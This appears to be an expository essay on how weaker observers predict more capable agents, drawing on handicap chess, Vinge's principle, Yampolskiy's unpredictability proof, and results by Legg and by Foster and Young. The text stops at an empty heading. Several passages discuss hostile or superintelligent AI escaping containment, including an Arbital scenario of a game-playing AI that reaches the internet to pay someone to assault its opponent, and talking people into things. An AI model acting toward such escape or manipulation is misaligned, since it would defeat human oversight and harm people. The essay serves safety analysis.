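# How less capable observers predict the behaviour of agents more capable than themselves

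## What a weaker observer needs to predict

People and institutions often have to predict the behaviour of others more capable than themselves. A small state has to guess what an empire will do, and engineers have to decide what an AI system might be able to do that they could not. Here, the *observer* is the party that predicts, and the *agent* is the more capable party whose behaviour the observer predicts. People usually predict one another by asking what they would do in the other's place. This method is less reliable when the other party is better at working out what to do, because the observer's answer is limited by the observer's own ability.

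### Four questions about a chess game

Chess is a clean example because its rules are fixed and ratings measure skill. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a match between its author, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100 on the international scale, and Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated rating of 3549. The best human player was rated 2853. A novice playing Stockfish can ask four questions about it, some much harder to answer than others.

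One thing the novice may want to predict is the program's next move, which is called *action prediction*. Dennett (1971) discussed this case in *Intentional Systems*. The best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program or the circuitry. He argued that an opponent does better to ask what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has. He called this the intentional stance. He acknowledged that it can fail because the opponent misjudges the machine's goals or information, because the goals don't single out one best move, or because the opponent is worse than the machine at finding that move. The novice has this last problem on nearly every move.

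*Outcome prediction* means predicting what result the agent will bring about, but not how, and the novice does this well. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, convert a rating gap into an expected score, with a draw worth half a point. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.92 per game, and for any lead above 735 points the figure rounds to 1.0. For the 2,449-point gap between the amateur and Stockfish, titotal puts the chance of a human win at one in 1.3 million, which matches the usual formula, 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) for a gap of D points.

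Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how an observer can predict the result of a stronger agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. A weak chess player would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help the weak player predict individual moves, but it does help them predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Theorists call this combination of less certainty about the action and more about the result "Vingean uncertainty". A reader who commented on the essay gave an everyday example: anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will switch on.

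A third kind of claim is the *limit judgement*, a claim that the agent cannot do something. The novice might say that no program could win without its queen. This is harder than naming the favourite, because the claim covers everything the agent might try, including ideas the observer has never had. Some limits in chess are provable; for example, a bare king cannot give checkmate. Elsewhere the observer may not know all the rules. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of someone in the tenth century trying to say what twentieth-century technology could not do.

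Finally, the observer needs to know what the agent wants, because predictions of outcomes depend on it. Dennett held that the observer can ask this without deciding whether a machine really has desires, since the prediction is the same if we speak of goal specifications instead. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict the arrival, provided that the friend is competent *and* wants him to catch the flight.

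Even in chess, a player's aim can be less obvious than winning. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play with pieces missing. According to the project's own account, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), these versions treat every opponent as strong enough to score half the points at the given handicap, so they often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly for them. An observer who expected them to press for a win against a weak opponent would predict the wrong result because of a mistake about their aim, even after judging their skill correctly.

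### Capability, power and performance

"More capable" makes sense only relative to a domain. Dennett's chess computer was a machine for playing chess and nothing else, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial". Arbital makes the point with animals: a bee can build a hive and a beaver a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. The novice at the board is the weaker party at chess and the stronger one at almost everything else, which includes pulling out the plug. (That ends the game. It reveals nothing about how well the program plays.)

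*Capability* in a domain is what an agent could achieve there under good conditions. *Power* also includes the agent's resources, position and numbers. Another comment on *Belief in Intelligence* suggests a test to distinguish them: if the surroundings change but the agent doesn't, its intelligence stays the same while its wealth rises or falls. The commenter adds that the distinction is less clear when someone's usual sharpness depends on a particular food or drug, which could count as part of the person or part of the environment. The computing time a program receives is hard to classify for the same reason.

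Handicap chess separates capability from power, because the far better player can start with weaker material. titotal removed Stockfish's queen and won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces. The human starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30 by the conventional count, and the ratio is 27 to 18 once all the bishops and knights are gone, so each trade increases the human's relative advantage. Results were about even when Stockfish started without two bishops instead. When only a rook was removed, titotal lost some twenty games before managing a draw and needed about thirty more to win one.

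The limit that titotal found, that a queen is too much to give away, applied to Stockfish as it stood and not to chess programs in general. Stockfish, as titotal noticed, does not set traps with a particular opponent's weaknesses in mind, whereas the Leela versions trained against a model of typical human play. In Jerusalem in November 2025, the version without a rook played 31 games against people rated from 1900 to 2463, who had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that a sister program playing without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14 to 2 in online blitz. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human now needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even in blitz with the version that gives away its queen. The comparison with titotal's games is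 loose, because blitz is a harsher test than those games may have been.

Resources are also worth more to a party that knows how to use them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster quoted by titotal, values an extra knight at about a thousand rating points when the weaker player is near international-master level, and at perhaps 600 when a player rated 1800 faces one rated 2400. Between average eight-year-olds he values it at about 50, because they will soon blunder a piece anyway. Time is a resource too. In a later challenge, the program gave up its queen for a knight and played titled opponents at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program had performed over a hundred points better at the faster settings than when people had three minutes plus one extra second per move. Even with the extra second, only one entrant, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong,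 finished ahead of the program, by 20 to 14.

Capability is also distinct from *observed performance*, which is what an agent has been seen to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophers that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the capability is missing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other reasons a language model may fail a single test item, including ambiguous wording and a fault in the software that reads its answers. A model may also succeed without having the capability, either by guessing right or because it saw the test questions in training, a problem that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives as a reason to separate benchmark results from the capabilities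 behind them.

More testing narrows the gap only if the errors are random. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, start from the textbook model of a human examination, in which the observed score φ is a true score θ plus random error ε that averages out to zero:

φ = θ + ε

For AI systems, they argue, this leaves out systematic shifts in the score caused by the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. Repeating the question in the same words a thousand times will remove the random error ε but not these shifts.

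### Being wrong in two directions

Observers can underestimate or overestimate what an agent can do, and handicap chess has supplied examples of both. For decades, people underestimated machines by taking it as obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any of them in a slow game. titotal used handicap chess to argue against an overestimate. Robert Miles had likened humanity's chances against a superhuman AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster, and had called it pointless to go into the details of the fight. titotal replied that the amateur can win with an extra queen, and that humans might have a comparable advantage in resources if they caught a hostile AI early. titotal also conceded that chess cannot show how large that advantage would have to be, and that secrecy, betrayal and new technology favour the cleverer side in the real world.

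Underestimating the chance of a harmful act can lead to a larger loss than overestimating it. Suppose that guarding against the act takes 1 unit of resources and being caught unguarded loses 50. Guarding is worthwhile whenever the chance of the act exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. An observer who estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 10% doesn't guard, and loses 5 units on average, 4 more than guarding would have taken. An observer who estimates 10% when the chance is really 1% uses 1 unit to avoid an average loss of 0.5, and so loses 0.5 more than necessary.

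Overestimation can equally be the worse error when the precaution requires a large sacrifice and the harm is mild or reversible. For example, a player who resigns a winning position out of respect for the opponent loses a game they could have won. Overestimation is also harder to discover. An observer who underestimates an agent finds out when it does something they thought impossible, but an observer who never dares to play never learns that the game was winnable.

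### Calibration and scoring

The observer is rarely certain, so the useful forecasts are probabilities, and these need to be scored. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, about 90 of them should happen.

FIDE's table is a standing forecast of this kind, and ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared it with results. In the 836 games where the gap was exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2%, while the table predicted 92%. Chance would move an average over that many games by only about one percentage point, so the table was overestimating the favourites, as it did across the middle range of gaps. It underestimated them at the largest gaps, because a rule that counts any gap above 400 points as 400 held the expected score at 92%, and the heaviest favourites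 scored much more than that. A single overall figure would have hidden these opposite errors.

Calibration alone is a low bar. White has twenty legal first moves in chess, and a novice who gives each of them 5% is perfectly calibrated and has predicted nothing. A scoring rule rewards forecasts that commit themselves and turn out right. The most common one, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Take titotal's ten games against the queenless Stockfish, of which the human won nine, and two forecasters of a human win:

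- 90% for every game: (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09
- 1% for every game: (9 × 0.99² + 1 × 0.01²) / 10 = 0.88

The second forecaster reasoned that the stronger player always wins, and did far worse than someone who professed complete ignorance.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish what must hold for any agent that meets certain assumptions, such as having a definite goal and pursuing it well, but not that a given agent meets them. For example, Dennett's method of predicting that a machine will make the most rational move is sound if the machine is optimally designed, but fails if the machine has a flaw.

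Experiments let researchers vary one thing and watch the effect, but only in a narrow setting. The Jerusalem organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and ruled out cheating, so the results are more reliable than those from casual online play. But there were only 31 games, and 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old. Official ratings tend to lag behind real strength at that age, so the program may have faced stronger players than the ratings suggest.

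A scored forecast has a different advantage, which is that the forecaster committed to it before the answer was known. From a large enough collection of these forecasts, we can tell in which direction a group errs and by how much, but seldom why. The collection covers only questions phrased clearly enough to settle.

Observing systems in ordinary use supplies far more data, but under uncontrolled conditions. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* charts the results of people who chose to play the handicapped program online, and suggests that these results may make the program look stronger than it is. People who keep winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. A single user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in one chart. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) raises a related difficulty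 with self-driving cars. Companies may count crashes and disengagements (moments when the automated system stops driving) accurately, but a lower count does not show that a car is safer until someone has established how the count relates to safety.

In historical cases, a weaker party judged a stronger one with its own survival at stake, which is rarely true of the other kinds. But historical cases have no control group, and people who study them already know how each one ended, which makes the correct forecast look easier than it was.

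## What theory says about predicting a smarter agent

### Vinge's Principle

The usual argument that a weaker observer cannot predict a stronger agent's moves began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author has to decide what the character does next, and can choose only actions the author can think of.

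Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the point by arguing that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. You can't play that well, so you don't know where it will move. To create a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers also had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided.

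The argument is sound, but it uses "predict" to mean naming the exact move in every position, without help and before the clock runs out. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objected to the last two conditions because a person could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and arrive at its exact moves. The commenter concluded that the principle holds for such programs only when time is limited. In practice, it always is. Someone who does one step of arithmetic per second would need about 32 years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that does a billion steps per second. That person would also be running the program by hand, not anticipating what it will do.

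### The comparison with RandomBlue

Deep Blue's builders were still confident that it would steer towards a win, an example of the Vingean uncertainty described earlier. Being surer of a game's result than of its moves seems paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how the two beliefs fit together by imagining a second player called RandomBlue.

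Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you estimate the probability of every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to the probabilities you would give for Deep Blue in the same position. Your forecast for the next move in any given position is therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

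A calculation much simpler than real chess shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a player has a won game and three possible moves, exactly one of which keeps the win. You think there is a 70% chance that the right move is A, 20% that it is B and 10% that it is C, and you are sure that Deep Blue will find it. Your forecast for Deep Blue is then 70, 20 and 10, and RandomBlue draws from the same numbers. Deep Blue keeps the win for certain. RandomBlue keeps it only when its draw happens to land on the right move:

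0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

After ten such positions in a row, RandomBlue's chance of still having a winning position is 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.2%, while Deep Blue's is still 100%. Only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, and a list of move probabilities doesn't show that dependence.

Suppose the player chooses C, the move you thought least likely. If the player is Deep Blue, you learn that C was the right move and that you had misread the position. If it is RandomBlue, you learn nothing about the position. C still has only a 10% chance of being right, so RandomBlue's chance of keeping its win has fallen from 54% to 10%. In a real game, Deep Blue doesn't start with a certain win, and a surprising move from it is bad news for you because it has probably found something better than the best move you could see, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is good news because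 it is probably a poor move chosen at random.

Arbital attributes this split to the observer's lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see at once everything that follows from what one already knows. An observer with unlimited computing power would work out the winning move, say B, and predict it with certainty. RandomBlue would then also play B, and the two players would no longer differ.

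Surprising behaviour is a sign of strength only if the agent is good in the domain and is pursuing the aim you think it is. The handicapped Leela programs that accepted early draws against weak opponents must have surprised some people, but they had not found a better way to win.

An observer can sometimes infer an agent's goal from its results. According to Arbital, if one short description covers the results of an agent's past actions, the observer can guess that this was the goal and expect similar results in future. An observer may even recognise competence without knowing the goal. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes had to keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently, and infer that someone very capable had built the machine, without knowing what the power was for.

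Designers who build something more capable than themselves face the same situation, as does an AI system that modifies its own code. They must approve the design without knowing what the new system will see, think or do at any given moment. Deep Blue's programmers could do this because they knew how the program searched through possible continuations and how it evaluated positions. They were confident in the program's method and aim, and that confidence was only as sound as their understanding of both.

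### Rich and simple domains

Vinge's Principle doesn't apply when the observer can play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can do so, and an opponent, however intelligent, can then only draw. The observer may not know which of several equally good squares the opponent will choose, but the choice doesn't affect the result.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when the observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Chess is too large for a novice to consider every strategy, so a strong chess program is uncontainable for the novice within the game. But it is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

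That second judgement depends on what the program is connected to. The full entry, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a tic-tac-toe player that can switch its transistors to form a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human opponent. Its options therefore always included actions in the real world, which is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe. The scenario is deliberately far-fetched, but the logic is ordinary. "It cannot beat me" can be proved for the game, but the proof is useful only if the agent can affect nothing else.

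In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. Suppose that someone in the eleventh century wants to cool a house. They would immediately understand the idea of running cold river water over the surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't make sense to them because they lack the physics that explains why it works. The loser of a chess game can often see afterwards why the winning move was good, whereas an observer who lacks the relevant facts could see the winning plan and still dismiss it.

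An agent that surprises people is not necessarily more capable than they are. Arbital points out that an AI system may search a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly and still be less competent overall, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be read this way. Unpredictability is therefore weak evidence of greater capability, even though an agent more capable than people in a rich domain will be somewhat unpredictable to them.

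### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the Deep Blue argument into a formal claim about superintelligence. He set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
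2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, which contradicts step 3, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The proof's conclusion depends on what step 1 supposes. If it supposes that a person can predict *every* decision, the proof establishes only that nobody can predict every decision, and leaves open how many they can predict. Yampolskiy accepts this. He writes that unpredictability limits how well statistical analysis can do, but doesn't prevent it from doing better than chance. Two years later, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and that it does not exclude predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful. They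 ask how much predictability short of perfection would be sufficient, and leave the question open.

If step 1 means that a person can predict *some* decisions, the proof fails at step 3. A chess player in check may have only one legal move. Any novice can predict that move, however strong the player is, without being able to play as well. Matching an agent's decisions shows equal ability only when they include those where extra ability makes a difference.

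Those decisions may be rare, so the proof allows the observer a high success rate, but that doesn't make the observer safe. Suppose that you correctly predict 95% of a stronger player's moves, and that your errors are independent. In a game of 40 moves you will miss two on average, and your chance of predicting the whole game is 0.95⁴⁰, about 13%. The moves you miss will tend to be ones you wouldn't have thought of yourself, and one of them can decide the game.

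The proof also doesn't account for time. Suppose a person needs a year to work out what the system decides in a second. The person has predicted the decision in the sense that step 1 requires, but few people would call the two equally smart, so step 3 fails again. Similarly, an observer can predict the system without being as smart as it is by running a second copy, because the copy supplies the intelligence. How useful such a prediction is depends on whether the observer can get it before the system acts and whether the copy faces the same circumstances as the original.

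Often an observer needs to predict only one decision, such as whether a system will ever delete a certain file. Yampolskiy cites a relevant result, Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. This holds however intelligent the program is, so it has nothing to do with a gap in intelligence. The theorem rules out only methods that work on every possible program, so engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote to make the proof possible.

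Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever. This assumes that safety depends on knowing the agent's exact actions, which may be true for some harms. For others, it is enough to know that every available action leads to an acceptable result, as when a chess novice plays a stronger opponent who can only move pieces. Yampolskiy himself cites a physics result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level of description even though their details can only be worked out by running them step by step.

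### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought predictable

Vinge's original claim was broader than the principle now named after him. In his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives, he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which their extrapolations led only to the unknowable. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on this claim, and 13 did. Yampolskiy quotes two of them at length as evidence that some things may still be predictable.

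The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would hold, and offered examples of what could be predicted:

- A superintelligence would start to colonise space, in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If there were several competing agents, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.
- A superintelligence would have great power to make the world match its values, so whoever knew those values would know roughly what the world would come to look like. People would create it and could influence its values, so the plausible outcomes might be fairly few.

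These are all outcome predictions, so they depend on what the agent wants. An observer who knows an agent's values can predict outcomes better as the agent becomes more powerful, because fewer obstacles can stop the agent from getting what it wants. For the same reason, a mistake about those values also matters more. In his third example, Bostrom assumes that the creators can find out which values they have given the system.

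Michael Nielsen, a physicist, called it "ridiculous" to claim that no useful predictions were possible. Predictions might become much less reliable, he wrote, but people could at least work on excluding some possibilities, starting with those that the laws of physics rule out. An observer can make limit judgements this way without imagining the agent's strategies, because a law that forbids a result forbids every route to it. But the observer must have the laws right. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors say we know the rules of chemistry so precisely, and understand so well where they come from, that we can believe even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Human psychology, by contrast, is complicated and partly unknown, and past discoveries about how to exploit it often came as a surprise, so an observer has far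 less reason to be confident about what a smarter agent could talk people into.

Vinge partly retreated in reply to his critics. He now claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which he thought was still very credible. He had earlier suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim.

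In a mailing-list message titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and said that the refined wording was hard to object to. On the same list, Finney (1998) made a comparison with ants, which can predict some aspects of what humans do. Ants show that some prediction remains possible across a large gap in intelligence, but they can seldom predict the human actions they would need to foresee to save their nest.

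### Sequences that defeat their predictors

The observers discussed so far have lacked time, ideas or knowledge. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave the observer unlimited computing power and data, and asked what it could still fail to learn. The agent here is any program that outputs an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The observer is another program, which reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

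Legg measured complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that does the job. A sequence of a million zeros followed by a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so Legg's results hold up to a constant.

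Legg's Lemma 3.2 favours the observer, because it shows that a trivial predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a million coin flips followed by endless zeros form a very complex sequence, since any program that prints it must contain the flips. A predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong about half a million times, and then never again. Legg notes that more sophisticated predictors can do the same with subtler patterns, such as an arbitrarily complicated string that repeats. An observer can therefore be far simpler than the thing it predicts, as long as the part that matters for the future is simple.

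The second result, Lemma 3.3, is that every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every single step. The construction is short. Call the predictor p. To produce each symbol, run p on the sequence so far, see what it guesses, and output the opposite:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

Suppose p guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are tied. At the start there is a tie, so p guesses 0 and the sequence begins with 1. Now 1 is more common, so p guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. That makes another tie, so p guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, a pattern a child would see, but p guesses every symbol wrong.

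The program that produces this sequence consists of p plus a short instruction to reverse its answer, so it is more complex than p by at most a small constant, which is the same for every predictor. Guessing randomly doesn't help p, because the generating program can estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess and output that one, limiting p to about the success rate of a coin flip. Legg also cites a related result by Dawid about probability forecasts, which shows that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.

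Each predictor has its own nemesis, but no sequence defeats every predictor. Any sequence that a program can generate is predictable by another program that runs the first one and reads off the next symbol (Lemma 3.1). The difficulty is to find one predictor that copes with many different sequences, which is the subject of Theorem 4.3. Suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. By Lemma 3.3, there is a sequence ω that p cannot learn, so ω must have a complexity above n. But ω is at most slightly more complex than p. Putting these together, with c for the constant:

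n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n itself. Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly that complexity is enough (Lemma 4.2). This predictor stores the number of programs of length n or less that produce endless sequences. It runs all the programs of that length in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then predicts using one whose output matches everything observed so far. Nobody could use this in practice, but it shows that the lower limit is nearly exact. Legg used similar arguments to extend the limit to measures of complexity that take computing time or memory into account.

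Complexity in Legg's sense is different from intelligence, so the theorem does not prove that only an equally intelligent observer can predict an intelligent agent. A million coin flips have enormous complexity but involve no skill, while a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line to the end, given unlimited time. An unintelligent predictor could therefore be much more complex than a brilliant agent. The theorem also concerns predictors that must handle *every* sequence up to a given complexity, and an observer who faces one particular agent has a narrower task.

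Lemma 3.3 matters more for the relation between observer and agent, because the program that generates the sequence defeats p only by containing a model of p and running it before choosing each output. The program is otherwise no cleverer than p, and it needs only enough computing power to run p. An agent can therefore be unpredictable to an observer of equal or even slightly greater ability, if it knows how the observer makes predictions and gains from proving them wrong. A much smarter agent that has no such model, or no interest in using it, may be quite easy to predict in the respects that matter to the observer.

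Under the definition of learning, a predictor succeeds if its mistakes eventually stop, but it may have no way to tell when they have. In the coin-flip example, someone who didn't know how the sequence was built could see a long run of correct guesses and still not know whether more mistakes would follow.

### When observer and agent are both players

Legg's generating program has a complete copy of its observer, which real agents seldom have. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that prediction can also fail between two equally rational players who know much less about each other and can learn only from each other's actions.

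Their example is matching pennies. Each day two players, A and B, simultaneously show heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. In theory, when the prize is always a dollar, each player shows heads at random half the time. Each can then predict the other correctly only in the sense of forecasting a 50% chance of heads.

Foster and Young changed the prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads, and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Each player's tastes stay the same from day to day, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

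Suppose that after ten days B seems to be alternating and is due to show tails. A predicts tails and so shows tails to match. But if B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same thing happens with any prediction that leads a player to a definite choice. Both players can be right about each other only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A rational player chooses at random only when both options look exactly equally good. If B thinks that there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads, then B's liking for the prizes, written u, must satisfy:

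0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake)

B's tastes were fixed before the game began and could have taken any value within a range. B could have reached only finitely many predictions after ten days, so the chance that B's tastes exactly satisfy one of these equations is zero. The same is true for A and on every other day, so on any given day at least one player is making a bad prediction.

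This version of the argument assumes that players think only about today's prize. Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players, who might give up a prize today to learn something or to mislead the opponent. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their options. If the players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs and learn only from observed actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. For other games with a finite number of options, and with a different kind of uncertainty about the payoffs, Foster and Young proved only that there is a nonzero chance of failure.

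The paper is less clear about how often the predictions fail. Foster and Young write in their own version that someone mispredicts in "almost every time period", but the abstract of the journal version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), says "a positive fraction of the time". The weaker wording fits the theorem better, because they define learning to predict as having an average error that shrinks to zero, and regular errors are enough to prevent that.

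Earlier work was more hopeful. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives at least a small probability to the strategy the other is using. Nachbar replied that this condition may be very hard to meet. In matching pennies, for instance, each player might assume at first that the other shows heads at random with some fixed but unknown probability. Each player's best response to that belief is to show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither then behaves in a way the other thought possible. In *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning*, Young later described the 2001 result as an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interactions.

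Prediction may still be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Players who know each other's payoffs may be able to predict each other's strategies, as in the dollar version of the game. The theorem also assumes that players learn from actions alone, so it doesn't cover an observer who can inspect how the other player decides. And in many situations the two parties don't want opposite things. If A and B both wanted their pennies to match, a correct prediction would give neither a reason to change.

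Foster and Young add that the failure concerns prediction by the players. Someone watching from outside may find regularities that neither player can use. Suppose each player uses the share of past days on which the other showed heads as the forecast for the next day, and makes the best reply to it. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then settle at their equilibrium values. A spectator who knows the game can therefore predict those averages, even while the players keep mispredicting each other from day to day. A forecaster who keeps the forecast private and does nothing the agent could notice is in the same position as this spectator, but one who takes precautions the agent can see becomes a player.

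## Inferring limits from fragility or dependence

An observer who can't follow a stronger agent's reasoning can still see it break, make silly mistakes or ask for help. These weaknesses are easy to notice and seem to show where the agent's abilities end. Written out as an argument, the reasoning is:

1. The agent breaks easily, fails at easy tasks or needs others to keep it going.
2. A highly capable agent would not.
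3. Therefore the agent is not highly capable, and there are difficult things it cannot do.

The first premise is usually true and easy to check, so the argument depends on the second. That premise needs separate testing in each of the four forms the argument takes:

- The agent has a weak body or fragile hardware, so it can't do anything that takes force.
- Its performance is erratic. It solves hard problems but fails easy ones, so it can't really understand the hard ones.
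- It depends on supplies such as food, money or electricity, so it can't act against whoever provides them.
- It depends on a teacher or on training data, so it can't surpass its source.

### How much one failure shows

Few people would defend the second premise as a strict law. A weaker version says only that highly capable agents fail less often, which makes a failure evidence of weakness but not proof. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak in some domain, and then sees it fail a simple test. If 60% of strong agents and 90% of weak ones fail that test, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this agent is strong:

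(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

The failure lowers the chance that the agent is strong from 50% to 40%. An observer who believes that only 5% of strong agents fail the test would lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%, after the same failure. These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the failure rate of strong agents. A weaker observer has seen few strong agents, so is likely to estimate that rate from how often an able person would fail.

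With the first set of numbers, passing the test is much stronger evidence than failing it. Only 10% of weak agents pass, compared with 40% of strong ones, so a pass raises the chance that the agent is strong to 80%. Repeated failures provide cumulative evidence only if they have separate causes. Three independent failures at the same rates would lower the chance to about 23%. If a single faulty camera caused all three, the observer learns almost nothing new from the second and third.

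### Weak bodies

Yudkowsky tests whether an agent's limits can be inferred from its body in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He describes early humans as they might have looked to an observer at the time. They had neither the teeth and claws of predators nor the shells, horns and venom of prey. The observer could have made a persuasive case that humans would never cut stone, melt metal or handle DNA, because their bodies don't produce steel, are far too cool to melt metal, and have fingers far too big for DNA. Human bodies still have these limits, but humans now do all three because they used simple tools to make better ones. The observer's mistake would have been to consider only what the body could do directly.

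Yudkowsky compares this with the claim that an AI can't do anything interesting over the internet unless a programmer builds it a robot body. His one counterexample refutes the general rule, but it is a weaker guide to what AI will do. Humans had hands, lived in groups that passed on what they learned, and took a very long time to get from stone tools to steel. An AI without a body would start without hands, but in a world full of factories and people who work for pay. It might progress faster than humans did, or get stuck on obstacles they never faced.

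Fragility does support the claim that someone can stop the agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can work out before then. A bullet can kill a physicist who knows how to design a bomb, but this helps only people who learn about the bomb in time, can reach the physicist and are willing to shoot. Even an observer with overwhelming force may fail to use it in time, as the Inca ruler Atahualpa did against a small Spanish party in 1532.

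### Erratic performance

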